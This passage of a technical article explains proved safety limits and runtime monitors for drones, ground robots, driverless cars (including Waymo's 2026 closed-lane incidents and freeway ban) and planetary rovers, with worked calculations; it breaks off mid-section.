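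The speed limit applies only to movement towards the fence. A drone 5 metres away, flying at 8 metres per second at 60 degrees to the shortest line to the fence, approaches it at 4 metres per second, which is slightly too fast. Balachandran and colleagues' filter multiplies the pilot's whole command by a factor between 0 and 1, here about 0.92, so the drone also flies more slowly along the fence. In their simulation of a drone inspecting a building, a shaky pilot entered the no-go zone at several places without the filter and never with it.

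The PVS proof that the speed limit keeps the drone out assumes that the delay between readings and the position error are negligible, so it doesn't cover the first two terms of the formula. Position errors can also exceed the 2σ allowance. If they follow a normal distribution, about one reading in 44 will place the drone more than 2σ too far from the fence. The limit on position is then a chance constraint, which holds only with a certain probability, although the formula looks like a guarantee.

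### Safeguard

A filter inside the drone's control software may fail when that software fails. In August 2010 an MQ-8 Fire Scout, an unmanned US Navy helicopter, stopped responding to commands during a test and entered protected airspace around Washington. Dill and colleagues use this example to argue for a fence that does not depend on the autopilot.

NASA's Safeguard is a separate box with its own processor and positioning system. It uses two methods to decide whether the drone is inside a zone: ray casting, and winding numbers, which count how many times the zone's outline goes round the drone's position. *SAFEGUARD*, by Young, Dill and colleagues, describes three boundaries for each zone. The drone must never cross the hard boundary. The terminate boundary is set back from it by the greatest distance the drone could travel after Safeguard ends the flight. The warning boundary is further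 out, at a multiple of that distance chosen by the operator. At the warning boundary, Safeguard alerts the pilot or autopilot, which can still turn the drone around. At the terminate boundary, it uses a separate connection to cut the motors or release a parachute.

The terminate distance depends on speed and height. Without air resistance or wind, a drone 30 metres up falls for about 2.5 seconds after its motors stop. In that time it travels 5 metres horizontally if it was flying at 2 metres per second, and almost 20 metres if it was flying at 8. Safeguard recalculates its boundaries throughout the flight, so a slow drone can fly much closer to the fence than a fast one.

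Young and colleagues tested the Safeguard box on an eight-rotor drone at NASA's Langley Research Center. In one series of tests, they disconnected the box from the drone's controls and flew the drone back and forth across the edge of a rectangular keep-in zone. Safeguard gave no false alarms and missed no crossings.

In another test, the drone flew along a street at 8 metres per second towards a no-go zone above an intersection. Safeguard's warning made it stop and back away. The drone approached twice more at lower speeds, getting closer to the zone each time before Safeguard turned it back. The team also simulated an autopilot that did not respond to the warning. When the drone reached the terminate boundary, Safeguard forced it to land before it entered the zone.

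These flights tested the timing of the signals under good conditions. They did not test how far the drone would fall with its motors off, because the team had it land instead to avoid damaging it. Young and colleagues list a better estimate of that distance, especially in wind, among the remaining work. A parachute would soften the impact but give the wind longer to carry the drone, so the boundary would have to be wider.

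Safeguard can keep a drone out of a zone by crashing it, which is acceptable over an empty field but perhaps not over a street.

### Handing over to a backup controller

A less drastic response is to let a backup controller fly the aircraft back. Engineers call this arrangement a simplex architecture, and its main controller can even be a neural network.

In 2024 Slagel, White and colleagues, in *A Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous UAS*, published a machine-checked proof of this arrangement in PVS. It uses three conditions. *S* is the safety limit, such as staying inside a keep-in zone. *M* is the monitor's condition, under which the main controller may fly. *G* describes situations the backup controller can handle. The general theorem says that *S* always holds if engineers can show three things:

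1. At the start, *S* holds, and so does *M* or *G*.
2. If the main controller flies while *M* held at the last check, *S* remains true until the next check, and then *M* or *G* holds.
3. If the backup controller takes over while *G* holds, *S* remains true however long it flies.

Whenever the monitor checks, either *M* holds and the main controller can continue, or *G* holds and the backup can safely take over. NASA has proved this step once for all vehicles, but engineers must still prove the three conditions for each new vehicle. Slagel and colleagues make it possible to prove the second condition without understanding the main controller, by assuming only a maximum speed. Even if a neural network gives absurd commands, it cannot make the aircraft fly faster than its engines allow, which limits how far the aircraft can travel between two checks.

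The interval between checks is therefore part of the safety case. One example in the paper is a drone that must keep a minimum distance from another drone it is following. If the follower can fly 10 metres per second faster than the leader, brakes at 2 metres per second squared and has its distance checked once a second, it may close 10 metres before the monitor reacts and another 25 while braking, so the backup must take over at least 35 metres before the minimum distance is reached. The formula printed in the paper gives only 24 metres for these values, because it treats the drone as if it were already braking during the second before the check. This is probably a slip in the text, since a prover should not accept it. But as with PolyCARP, the proof covers only the version that the prover checked, and an engineer who copied the printed formula would build an unsafe monitor.

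### Aircraft that cannot stop

A multirotor drone can brake and hover, but a fixed-wing aircraft has to keep moving to stay in the air, so its backup controller must have room to turn the aircraft.

Slagel and colleagues work through this case for a circular keep-in zone. The main controller may fly the aircraft within an inner circle. If the monitor finds the aircraft outside that circle, the backup controller turns it left until it points at the centre, then flies it straight there. The ring around the inner circle must be at least as wide as the distance the aircraft covers between two checks plus the diameter of its turn.

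Suppose the aircraft flies at up to 12 metres per second along one map axis and 16 along the other, so its overall speed is at most 20. It turns at 0.5 radians (about 29 degrees) per second, and the monitor checks once a second. Its turning radius is 20/0.5 = 40 metres, so the ring must be 20 + 80 = 100 metres wide. A multirotor with the same top speed that can brake at 5 metres per second squared would need a ring only 60 metres wide.

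The inner circle also has a minimum size. If the circle is too small, the aircraft's turn can enclose the centre, so the aircraft never points at the centre. The proof requires a radius of more than 2 × (12 + 16)/0.5 = 112 metres. The smallest permitted zone therefore has a radius of about 212 metres, and the main controller can use only 28 percent of its area.

In the model, the aircraft starts turning at once and there is no wind. A real aircraft has to bank first, which widens the turn, and a strong wind can push it outwards. Engineers can enlarge the ring to allow for both, but the proof does not establish how much larger it must be.

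### Where the zones come from

All these methods assume the polygon is correct, so even a perfect check can miss a current no-go zone if the map is out of date. Safeguard follows aviation standards for this sort of data, which require that the zones be accurate, complete and up to date, and that any alteration on the way to the aircraft be detectable.

Legal requirements for ordinary drones are weaker. The US rules for small commercial drones, known as Part 107, took effect in 2016. As Young and colleagues note, most of them restrict how drones are flown, for example to heights below 400 feet, and do not prescribe equipment. The EU's product rules of 2019 require a "geo-awareness" function in several classes of drone, but it only has to warn the pilot of a likely violation. Software from DJI, the largest maker of consumer drones, used to block flights in restricted areas such as those around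 airports. In January 2025 DJI replaced these blocks in the United States with warnings that the pilot can dismiss. This helps pilots who have permission to fly in those areas, but it also means the software no longer stops pilots who don't.

California has moved in the other direction for driverless cars. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles, which licenses driverless fleets, announced new rules in April 2026 in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*. The rules let local emergency officials send companies a temporary no-go zone. Cars outside the zone must not enter, and within two minutes of receiving the message the company must direct the cars inside to leave. A car travelling at 105 kilometres per hour covers 3.5 kilometres in two minutes, so the cars still have to recognise the danger themselves in the first moments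 of an emergency.

### Waymo's cars in closed freeway lanes

Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, had this problem repeatedly in 2026. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo filed with the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, describes the spring incidents. In April, six cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs and into construction zones that had been planned in advance. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where construction was under way. Waymo stopped its freeway service, updated the software on 3,871 cars and began to resume the service on 25 June.

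The new software was supposed to recognise construction zones better, weigh them more heavily against other hazards and slow the car down if it might be in one. Waymo also changed how it identified planned closures.

*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight more incidents with closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and another three on 9 November. The last three came three days after Waymo had narrowed the conditions for freeway driving to avoid closed lanes, according to *Waymo explique que ce rappel fait suite à 11 nouveaux incidents*, a translated Reuters story on Boursorama. In a separate incident on Interstate 280, a Waymo car drove briefly onto the shoulder to get past police cars that were holding back traffic.

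On 11 November, the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from all California freeways. In its order, the DMV called the cars "an imminent hazard to public safety" because they had repeatedly entered active construction zones (quoted in CBS News, *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*). Waymo then suspended driverless freeway rides in its other markets, for the second time that year, and recalled all 4,488 of its cars. Its service on city streets continues.

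The DMV cited an entry by three cars near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) dates it to 5 November, but the recall filing lists three cars on 9 November. These may be two incidents, or one of the dates may be wrong.

### Rule, map or perception

According to Waymo's filing, the cars in the spring incidents failed to recognise the construction zone, gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway, or both. The first cause is a failure of perception, and the second is a failure of the rule. A car that recognises a closed lane and enters it anyway is weighing the closure against other considerations instead of treating it as an invariant.

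An invariant that keeps the car out of closed lanes would not necessarily be safer. If a truck stops suddenly ahead, an empty lane behind a row of cones may be the best place to go. The rule would need a precise exception to allow this, and Waymo has not published how its software weighs entering a closed lane against other dangers.

The map seems to have been part of the problem in Phoenix, where the closures were planned and could have been entered as no-go zones before the cars set out. Waymo's change to how it identifies planned closures suggests that the cars lacked this information or did not use it properly. A map would have been little help on Interstate 280, where the police cars formed a closure that moved with the traffic.

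Less is known about the autumn. In The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*, Waymo says only that, in unusual circumstances, a car may enter a closed lane and keep driving in it. It has not said whether the cars detected the cones, whether the closures were on their maps or why the June update was not enough. It is also unclear how many closed lanes the cars handled correctly, so a failure rate cannot be calculated from the eleven incidents.

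Waymo reports no collisions or injuries in these incidents, and an analysis in the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) found that Waymo's crash rate per mile is falling. But crash statistics are poor evidence about rare situations such as construction zones, where workers stand next to the lane and one car driving in can kill several people.

The ban is itself a no-go zone, and a much easier one to enforce. Freeways are on the map and do not move, so a car can obey the ban without recognising cones. But the ban stops all of Waymo's driverless freeway rides, even though the great majority presumably never came near a closed lane. The DMV will lift it once Waymo shows that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles. At the end of November, Waymo was still working on a fix.

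## A ground robot with a proved stopping rule

The speed limit that keeps a drone behind its fence allows for the delay between position readings, but its proof does not. Mitsch and colleagues proved a similar rule for ground robots and included the delay in the proof. Their robot makes a new decision at least every ε seconds and cannot react in between. The rule determines when the robot may accelerate near a fixed obstacle and when it must brake.

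### Where the stopping distance comes from

Suppose the robot drives straight at an obstacle at speed *v*. It can accelerate at up to *A* and brake at *b*. In the worst case it accelerates fully until its next decision, ε seconds later. By then it has covered

*εv + Aε²/2*

and its speed has risen to *v + Aε*. It then brakes to a standstill. A vehicle braking at *b* from speed *u* needs *u/b* seconds at an average speed of *u/2*, so it travels *u²/(2b)*. With *u = v + Aε*, the braking distance is

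*(v + Aε)²/(2b) = v²/(2b) + (A/b)(Aε²/2 + εv)*

Adding the two distances gives the condition for accelerating:

*distance > v²/(2b) + (A/b + 1)(Aε²/2 + εv)*

The first term is the braking distance from the current speed. The last bracket is the distance covered before the next decision. The 1 in front of it counts that distance, and *A/b* adds the extra braking distance needed at the higher speed.

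For a robot that is moving at 1 metre per second, accelerates and brakes at 1 metre per second squared, and decides every 0.1 seconds, the first term is 0.5 metres. The robot covers 0.105 metres while accelerating until its next decision, and doubling this gives 0.21 metres. It may therefore accelerate only if the obstacle is more than 0.71 metres away.

Engineers can also use the condition to find a safe speed. For a robot with the same acceleration and braking but a decision every 0.05 seconds, Mitsch and colleagues calculate a limit of 1.48 metres per second in a corridor with 1.25 metres of clearance. The limit falls to 0.61 metres per second in a doorway with 0.25 metres of clearance.

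The rule also covers curves, because a robot on an arc never gets further from its starting point than one driving the same distance straight ahead. The proof treats the robot as a point, so engineers have to enlarge the obstacles to account for its shape. The proof also simplifies the arithmetic by measuring distance as the larger of the gaps along the two map axes. This can understate the true distance by a factor of up to √2, which makes the robot brake earlier than necessary.

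### Why the robot can keep the condition true

The invariant behind the rule is simpler than the condition for accelerating:

*always (distance > v²/(2b))*

It means that the robot can still stop in time. To prove it, one has to show that no permitted action can break it. Call the difference between the two sides the margin. While the robot approaches the obstacle with acceleration *a*, the distance shrinks at the rate *v* and the braking distance changes at the rate *va/b*. The margin therefore changes at the rate

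*−v(1 + a/b)*

Under full braking *a = −b*, so the margin stays constant until the robot stops. Accelerating shrinks the margin, but the condition for accelerating ensures that some is left at the next decision. Braking is then still safe, and the same argument applies from there.

For example, a robot 0.80 metres from the obstacle may accelerate. A tenth of a second later it is 0.695 metres away and moving at 1.1 metres per second. Accelerating again would require 0.835 metres of clearance, so it has to brake, and it stops 9 centimetres short of the obstacle.

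This version of the robot can only accelerate fully, brake fully or stand still. Mitsch and colleagues also proved a version that allows any acceleration in between and uses the chosen value in place of *A*. At 1 metre per second, the example robot could then hold its speed until it was 0.60 metres away.

### When the obstacle moves

A moving obstacle can approach at up to some speed *V* for as long as the robot needs to stop, which adds

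*V(ε + (v + Aε)/b)*

to the required distance. The example robot needs up to 1.2 seconds, so a person walking towards it at 1 metre per second adds 1.2 metres, for a total of 1.91.

The guarantee is also weaker. The robot will be standing still if a collision happens, but nothing it does can stop a person from walking into it. A robot could satisfy this by stopping just around a blind corner. A stricter version also leaves the obstacle room to react and brake. If the obstacle needs half a second to react and brakes at 1 metre per second squared, the total rises to 2.91 metres. Another version, for robots that can't see in every direction, makes the robot responsible only for obstacles in its field of view and requires that it can stop within that area.

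Planning for the worst case can make a robot very slow. If obstacles may approach at 1 metre per second, the speed limit in the doorway falls from 0.61 to 0.12 metres per second. The limit is zero for a robot that has twice the acceleration and braking and makes a decision every 0.1 seconds, if obstacles may move at 2 metres per second.

### From the proof to machine code

Mitsch and colleagues wrote their model in differential dynamic logic, a formal language for systems that combine program steps with continuous motion. The controller chooses an action, differential equations describe the motion until the next decision, and the cycle repeats. The safety claim has the form

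*start → [repeat (choose an action; move for up to ε seconds)] distance > 0*

The square brackets mean "after every possible run". Angle brackets mean "after at least one possible run" and are used to state that a robot can reach its goal.

KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for this logic, uses an invariant to cover any number of passes through the cycle. The proof must show that the invariant holds at the start, that each pass preserves it, and that it rules out a collision. The prover automates much of the work, but a person usually has to find a suitable invariant.

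In *A Formal Safety Net for Waypoint Following in Ground Robots*, Bohrer, Tan and colleagues (2019) built a chain of proofs from the model to the machine code, so that such a proof applies to the program that runs on the robot. Their robot follows a path of straight lines and arcs, with a range of permitted speeds at each waypoint. For safety, they proved that the robot stays in a corridor around the path and is within the speed range whenever it is at the waypoint. They also proved that the robot can always reach the waypoint at a permitted speed, as long as it is moving and the waypoint is ahead of it. This second theorem rules out a safety rule so strict that the robot gets stuck.

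To be slow enough at the waypoint, the robot has to start braking in time. On a straight path, if *h* is the highest permitted speed there and *r* is the tolerance around the path, the condition is

*εv + aε²/2 + ((v + aε)² − h²)/(2b) + r ≤ distance to the waypoint*

When *h* = 0, this equals the earlier stopping distance plus the tolerance. On curves, everything except *r* is multiplied by up to 4, because the corridor's inner edge is shorter than its outer edge.

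The safety proof took 279 manual interactions and about 54,000 automatic steps, and the second proof took 589 interactions and about 226,000 steps. Engineers can reuse both proofs for any robot that fits the model by filling in the robot's braking, acceleration and reaction time.

A tool called ModelPlex then derives a monitor from the proved model, and VeriPhy compiles it into machine code. VeriPhy also produces proofs that the compiled program does only what the model allows, even with the computer's limited numerical precision. Using these tools avoids the hand translation that introduced bugs into PolyCARP.

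The software that steers the robot remains untrusted. The monitor compares each action the software proposes with the proved conditions and brakes if the action doesn't satisfy them. It also checks whether the robot's movement since the last measurement fits the model. If it doesn't, the monitor also brakes, but the full guarantee doesn't apply because the robot has just done something the proof assumes it can't do.

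### Speed against agreement with the model

Bohrer and colleagues tested the monitor in AirSim, a simulator with detailed vehicle physics. They compared several steering programs with amateur human drivers on three courses, using a tolerance of 1 metre. The table shows how often the monitor rejected an action and how often the car's motion did not fit the model.

| Course | Driver | Average speed (m/s) | Actions rejected | Motion outside the model |
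|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium turns | Program, slow setting | 6.3 | 0.1% | 8% |
| | Program, fast setting | 12.6 | 0.2% | 14% |
| | Human | 9.9 | 1.1% | 41% |
| Tight turns | Program, slow setting | 4.0 | 1.0% | 4% |
| | Program, fast setting | 4.7 | 4.7% | 11% |
| | Human | 9.7 | 3.6% | 21% |
| Wide, fast curves | Program, either setting | 29.5 | 0.2% | 66% |
| | Human | 28.9 | 0.3% | 48% |

There were no safety violations. A cruder program, which switched between hard left and hard right, could not complete the fast course.

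The car usually left the model more often when it drove faster. The model describes a car that follows its arc with only small deviations, and at almost 30 metres per second the simulated car strayed too far from the arc. Bohrer and colleagues write that the formal guarantees apply most of the time, which is true of the program on the two slower courses. On the fast course, its motion failed the check about two times in three. The car's clean record on that course was observed in testing and does not follow from the proof.

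A larger tolerance would make the motion check easier to pass but would also widen the corridor that must be free of obstacles.

### What the proof takes for granted

Bohrer and colleagues' guarantee assumes perfect sensors. Mitsch and colleagues' stopping rule allows for bounded sensor errors. In the example, a position error of up to 10 centimetres raises the required distance from 0.71 to 0.81 metres. If instead the measured speed may be 0.1 metres per second too low, the robot has to calculate with 1.1 metres per second rather than 1, which raises the distance from 0.71 to about 0.84 metres.

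The waypoint monitor also does not check whether the plan is safe. It keeps the robot close to its path at the right speed, even if the path runs through a wall. A person or another program has to check that the whole corridor is free of obstacles.

The braking value *b* is the hardest assumption to defend outdoors. It is how quickly the robot actually slows down, which depends on the ground as well as the brakes. On gravel or sand, the wheels can stop turning while the robot keeps sliding, and a value of *b* measured on a workshop floor is then too high.

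Suppose loose ground halves the example robot's braking to 0.5 metres per second squared. The first term doubles to 1 metre and the factor *A/b* + 1 rises from 2 to 3, so the robot needs

*1 + 3 × 0.105 = 1.315 metres*

A robot that still used the old value could start accelerating just over 0.71 metres from the obstacle. It would reach 1.1 metres per second, brake as hard as it could and hit the obstacle at almost 0.8 metres per second. The theorem would still be true, but it would not apply to this robot because it assumes better grip.

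Mitsch and colleagues cover this case with a factor between 0 and 1 that reduces the effect of the robot's commands. The worst case is full acceleration on firm ground followed by weak braking on slippery ground. Their proof holds for any minimum value of the factor above zero, but someone has to determine that minimum for the ground in question. A slip measurement like Curiosity's doesn't provide it, because a slip of 0.5 while driving does not mean that braking is halved. Such a slip is only a warning that *b* may be too high.

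Slopes cause a similar problem. On a 3-degree downhill slope, gravity reduces the braking by about 0.5 metres per second squared and increases the acceleration by the same amount. The reducing factor doesn't cover the added acceleration, so engineers would also have to raise *A*, and the required distance becomes 1.43 metres. At 6 degrees, brakes that achieve 1 metre per second squared on level ground could not slow the robot at all.

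The monitor's check on motion can detect weak braking, but only once the robot brakes. After braking for a tenth of a second from 1.1 metres per second, the robot should be moving at 1.0. If it is moving at 1.05, the measurement doesn't fit the model and the monitor responds by braking, which the robot is already doing. It would be safer to test the brakes on new ground while the robot still has plenty of room to stop. The speed measurement also needs a source other than the wheels, because a locked wheel reads zero even when the robot is sliding.

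Curiosity is so slow that it hardly has this problem. Even with braking of 0.5 metres per second squared, it would stop within two millimetres.

### Safe-ROS and the fixed five centimetres

More recent work has applied proofs to software that engineers use on real robots. The Robot Operating System (ROS) is a widely used framework for connecting a robot's programs, but its navigation software has no safety proofs. In *Safe-ROS*, Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis (2025) added a small supervising program, called an agent, to a four-wheeled robot for inspecting nuclear sites. If the robot's laser scanner detects an obstacle within 5 centimetres, the agent must stop the robot immediately.

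They used a model checker to verify this property of the agent:

*always (if it believes "too close", then eventually it believes "stopped")*

The agent records "stopped" as a belief after sending the stop command, without measuring the robot's speed, so the property would hold even if the brakes had failed. The property also replaces "immediately" with "eventually", because the model checker can't express deadlines.

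A second proof covers the program that passes speed commands from the navigation software to the motors. It shows that the program sends only a speed of zero after a stop request and otherwise passes commands on unchanged. Benjumea and colleagues proved this for a model written in Dafny, a programming language with built-in verification, but the robot runs a version written in Python.

The agent monitors the unverified navigation software during operation. In a simulated nuclear store, the agent had to intervene so often that the team changed the navigation settings, and the agent still stopped the robot several more times. In the laboratory, the researchers moved cones and barrels into the robot's path, and the robot stopped every time it detected one within the limit.

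These tests support the rule at the speeds the team used, but the 5-centimetre distance does not change with speed. With the acceleration, braking and reaction time from the example above, a robot would be guaranteed to stop within 5 centimetres only at speeds up to about 0.15 metres per second. A faster robot would need a longer distance, which could be calculated from the stopping rule.

Benjumea and colleagues list several things their proofs leave out, including perception errors, delayed messages, and imperfect motors and brakes. In the prototype, the agent and the navigation software share a laser scanner and a computer, so a single fault could disable both. Stopping isn't always safe either, because a robot in a nuclear store may stop next to a hazard.

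### Checking Autoware against a proved model

Autoware is an open-source driving system used in research and on real vehicles. Ishii (2026), in *Verifying Autoware Controller Node by Combining Model Verification and Runtime Monitoring*, studied the part of Autoware that computes steering and acceleration, using a slightly changed version of Bohrer and colleagues' model. Ishii proved both theorems again in a current version of KeYmaera X because the old proofs relied on commands that KeYmaera X no longer supports.

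The proofs cover the model, not Autoware's own code. To compare the two, Ishii ran 163 driving tasks on a map of Shinjuku in Tokyo, using both a simple simulator and a more realistic one called AWSIM. A monitoring script then went through the recordings in short stretches, checking whether the car met the model's conditions in each stretch and whether it reached the waypoint it was heading for at the start of that stretch. The simple simulator produced about 2,700 stretches and AWSIM about 2,000. The table gives the results for a tolerance of 0.2 metres in position and 0.8 metres per second in speed.

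| Result | Simple simulator | AWSIM |
|---|---|---|
| Starting conditions not met | 9.4% | 11.2% |
| All conditions met, waypoint reached | 83.9% | 77.3% |
| All conditions met, waypoint missed | 0% | 0% |
| A later condition broken, waypoint reached | 1.1% | 1.2% |
| A later condition broken, waypoint missed | 5.7% | 10.3% |

The third row, the most important, shows that a car that met all the conditions also reached its waypoint at every tolerance Ishii tried. This was not certain in advance, because the second theorem guarantees only that some permitted series of actions leads to the waypoint, and Autoware might have chosen another.

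The tolerance has to match the car's real accuracy. With a tolerance of 5 centimetres, the share of stretches that met all the conditions and reached the waypoint fell to 63.9 percent in the simple simulator and 43.7 percent in AWSIM. Very large tolerances also caused more violations, partly because the car then has to reach the right speed further from the waypoint. Ishii concludes that Autoware follows its path to within about 0.2 to 0.4 metres and 0.8 metres per second.

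The results may somewhat overstate performance on sharp turns. Seven tasks in the simple simulator and 19 in AWSIM produced no recordings because planning or control failed, and failures in AWSIM were more common on tight curves. Ishii also assumed a limit of 1.5 metres per second squared for both acceleration and braking, but some recorded commands reached 2.5.

The script analysed the drives only after they ended, so it couldn't brake the car. Ishii thinks it is fast enough to run during a drive, but leaves that and collision avoidance to future work. For now, a car could meet every condition while following a path into a parked truck.

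## Computing and capping the probability of a violation before the drive

A proof about braking needs a lower bound on the ground's grip, and on loose soil nobody can be sure of one. Wheel slip poses the same problem, because a patch of sand may support a wheel or give way under it, and images often don't show which. Planners can still set a chance constraint, such as "the probability of getting stuck on this drive is at most 2 percent". A program can check this constraint before the drive if someone supplies probabilities for the terrain.

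### One equation for each cell

The usual model, a Markov decision process, divides the map into cells and lists, for each cell and action, where the rover may end up and with what probability. Once a policy fixes the action in every cell, the rover's path depends only on chance, and solving a set of equations, one per cell, gives the probability of ever getting stuck.

Suppose the direct route crosses three steep cells. On each try, a steep cell lets the rover through with probability 0.90, holds it in place with probability 0.08 and traps it for good with probability 0.02. A rover that is held tries again. If *x₁*, *x₂* and *x₃* are the probabilities of eventually being trapped, starting from the first, second and third cell, then

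*x₁ = 0.02 + 0.08x₁ + 0.90x₂*

*x₂ = 0.02 + 0.08x₂ + 0.90x₃*

*x₃ = 0.02 + 0.08x₃*

The last equation gives *x₃* = 0.02/0.92 = 0.0217. Substituting this into the second gives *x₂* = 0.0430, and the first then gives *x₁* = 0.0638. The rover therefore has a 6.4 percent chance of getting trapped on the slope. This is slightly more than three times 2 percent because the rover sometimes needs several tries to cross a cell.

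A detour crosses ten flat cells, each of which traps the rover with probability 0.001, so its total risk is 1 − 0.999¹⁰, or 1.0 percent. A 2 percent cap rules out the slope, so the rover takes the detour, even though it is more than three times as long.

The program can solve these equations one at a time, starting at the end of the route, unless a rover that fails to get through slides back into the previous cell. The equation for *x₂* then contains both *x₁* and *x₃*, so the program has to solve all three equations together. If a rover held in the first cell stays there, the risk rises to 6.7 percent.

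The risk depends on the policy as well as the ground. If the rover gives up on the slope the first time a cell holds it, drives back safely and takes the detour, its risk is 5.6 percent, lower than 6.4 percent but still far above the cap.

Probabilistic model checkers do these calculations for models with many thousands of states. *Probabilistic Model Checking* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, 2025) traces the method back to the 1980s and describes robots in offices and care homes that ran it repeatedly as part of their control software. *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (Volk, Heck and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates Storm, a widely used tool, on a children's board game with about 22,500 states. Storm finds the best policy for the game and calculates its probability of winning as 0.63. It can also optimise one quantity while keeping another above a threshold, which a rover planner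 could use to find the fastest route that meets a risk cap.

The basic method assumes the rover always knows which cell it is in. If its position is uncertain, the policy can depend only on what the rover observes. No algorithm can solve every problem of that kind exactly, so tools such as Storm calculate lower and upper bounds.

The probabilities of individual moves are inputs to the model. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) models a robot that drives between waypoints in an area with radiation, where each move uses energy and has a set probability of entering a forbidden zone. The model checker can use these probabilities to compute the chance of a violation over the whole mission, but it can't check whether they are accurate.

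### Exploring Mars with a way back

Moldovan and Abbeel (2012) defined safety differently in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, an early application to real Martian terrain data. They required that a rover be able to return to its starting point, with at least a chosen probability, whenever its operators recalled it. They simulated a rover like Curiosity exploring an area of 2 by 1 kilometres, using a height map made from orbital images and divided into 5,000 squares, each 20 metres across.

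The rover could drive down slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb slopes of only up to 5 degrees, the steepest it was expected to climb without slipping. It could therefore enter a crater and be unable to leave. The rover had only rough estimates of the terrain's height at first and measured it more accurately as it got closer to the terrain. The table shows how much each simulated rover reduced the entropy (a measure of uncertainty) of its height map in 15,000 steps.

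| Required probability of being able to return | Drop in entropy | Planning time per step |
|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 7,680 | 5.9 seconds |
| 0.90 | 12,660 | 10.9 seconds |
| 0.70 | 35,975 | 4.6 seconds |
| None | 3,214 | 1.6 seconds |

Even the strictest of these limits more than doubled what the rover learned compared with having no limit, because the unrestricted rover soon got stuck in a crater. The rover learned still more when the limit was loosened, but at 0.70 the operators accept a 30 percent chance that it can't come back. At a required probability of 1, the rover could not explore at all.

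A simpler version of the limit replaced the uncertain terrain with a single model that used average probabilities, and even at 0.98 it did as badly as no limit. To see why, suppose a ramp out of a crater is either always passable or never passable, with equal probability. Averaged over the two cases, each attempt has a 50% chance of success. A planner that uses this average calculates that a rover that keeps trying will eventually get out, but half of such rovers never will. The equations for the steep cells in the first example have the same weakness. They treat each try as independent, but a rover stuck in soft sand will probably meet the same sand on the next try.

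Deciding whether any policy meets Moldovan and Abbeel's limit is computationally intractable in general, so their algorithm enforces a stricter condition that is easier to compute. It also replans after every step, and each new plan may use the full 2 percent again, so 0.98 does not limit the risk over all 15,000 steps. The experiment covered a single area and treated only the heights as uncertain. It accounted for soil only through the fixed 5-degree limit, which Curiosity has since far exceeded. Later researchers have mostly studied the soil, learning from data how much a rover will slip, and risk measures that account for how bad a failure would be.

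### From slope and soil to a probability

Endo, Taniai and colleagues (2023), in *Risk-aware Path Planning via Probabilistic Fusion of Traversability Prediction for Planetary Rovers*, predict slip in two stages. A neural network estimates the probability of each soil type from the colour of the ground. For each type, a Gaussian process fitted to earlier slip measurements then gives the expected slip at every slope angle and a standard deviation, which describes how far the real slip tends to stray from the prediction. A Gaussian process is a statistical method whose uncertainty grows where it has few measurements nearby.

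The probability of exceeding a slip cap can depend as much on the standard deviation as on the prediction. Suppose the predicted slip is 30 percent, the cap is 60 percent and the errors follow a normal distribution. With a standard deviation of 10 points, the cap is three standard deviations above the prediction, and slip exceeds it 0.13 percent of the time. With a standard deviation of 15 points, the cap is two standard deviations above the prediction, and slip exceeds it 2.3 percent of the time, about 17 times as often.

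A planner can turn this into a simple check:

*predicted slip + z × standard deviation ≤ cap*

The multiplier *z* is 1.645 for a permitted probability of 5 percent and 2.326 for 1 percent. With a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, the left side is 54.7 percent for a permitted probability of 5 percent, which passes, and 64.9 percent for 1 percent, which fails.

This check covers a single step. If each step has a 2.3 percent risk of a violation, the risk of at least one violation over ten independent steps is 21 percent. Adding the steps' risks gives an upper bound for the whole drive even if the steps are not independent, so a cautious planner can divide the total permitted risk among the steps.

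If the soil type is uncertain, a single normal distribution can badly understate the risk. Suppose the ground is firm with probability 0.9, with a predicted slip of 20 percent and a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. Otherwise it is loose, with a predicted slip of 70 percent and a standard deviation of 10 points. A planner that considers only the more likely soil calculates almost no chance of slip exceeding 60 percent. A normal distribution with the same overall mean and standard deviation as the two soils combined gives 1.5 percent. The correct figure is 8.4 percent, nearly all of it from the loose soil. Endo and colleagues therefore keep the separate predictions and weight them by the probability of each soil.

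### Averaging the worst outcomes

A chance constraint limits the probability that slip exceeds the cap, but not the size of the excess. That suits collisions, which either happen or don't, but a slip of 62 percent delays a rover somewhat, while a slip of 100 percent may end its mission. Endo and colleagues instead use conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average over a chosen share of the worst outcomes, such as the worst 5 percent.

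On two hypothetical routes, slip is normally 30 percent, but it reaches 62 percent in 5 cases out of 100 on the first and 100 percent in 1 case out of 100 on the second. Under a rule that slip may exceed 60 percent at most 2 percent of the time, the first route fails and the second passes. CVaR, taken here as the average slip over the worst 1 percent of cases, is 62 percent for the first route and 100 percent for the second, so the first route is better by that measure.

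This preference depends on the chosen share. Over the worst 5 percent, the second route averages (100 + 4 × 30)/5 = 44 percent and looks better than the first, which still averages 62. Accounting for rare disasters requires a small share, but the result then depends on the part of the distribution with the least data.

If errors are normally distributed, the average slip over the worst 5 percent of outcomes (the CVaR) is 2.06 standard deviations above the predicted slip. For ground with a predicted slip of 30 percent and a standard deviation of 15 points, that average is 60.9 percent. The ground therefore fails a CVaR limit of 60 percent, but it passes a chance constraint that allows slip above 60 percent up to 5 percent of the time.

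CVaR can also guide the choice of a long route. In *Risk-Averse Traversal of Graphs with Stochastic and Correlated Edge Costs*, Lamarre and Kelly (2025) used a map made from orbital images to plan a simulated drive past Séítah, a rough region on the floor of Jezero Crater. Their rover covers 150 metres per sol where it can drive itself and 20 where people have to guide it. It can follow a long, known route around the region or try shortcuts whose difficulty is revealed only on arrival. The table gives the travel time in sols for the four policies they compared.

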